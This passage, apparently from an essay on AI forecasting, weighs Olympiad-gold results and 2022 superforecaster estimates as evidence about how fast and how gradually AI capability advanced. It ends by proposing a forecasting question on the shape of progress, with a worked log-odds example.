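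The bet was about a date, so its outcome is little evidence of whether progress was gradual. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of that year's gold mark, and in 2025 the winning score was 35. That is a sudden jump if we count gold medals, but only one more solved problem if we count points. The points may understate the change, though, because in 2024 people had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. The 2025 systems read the problems in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limits.

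The Forecasting Research Institute had asked a larger group a similar question in 2022. Its superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated how well models would score by mid-2025 on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

These results are good evidence that progress was faster than most forecasters expected, but weak evidence about whether it was gradual, because a sudden jump and a steady trend that is steeper than people think would both exceed their forecasts. The questions also overlap. A single advance in mathematical reasoning could raise scores on both MATH and the Olympiad, so several failed forecasts may reflect one mistake.

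A forecasting question about gradualness would need to be about the shape of progress. For example, forecasters could estimate the probability that a single year will account for more than half of a benchmark's total gain between 2027 and 2031. The answer would be no if yearly scores in log-odds went 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and yes if they went 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, although both series end at the same level. The question would need to specify the scale as well as the dates. In percentage points, a steady rise from log-odds of −6 to 6 in four equal yearly steps gains 45 points in each of the two middle years and under 5 in each of the others, so the answer would be no. If the same rise came half a year later, so that the scores went from −7.5 to 4.5, one year would account for 64 of the 99 points and the answer would be yes.
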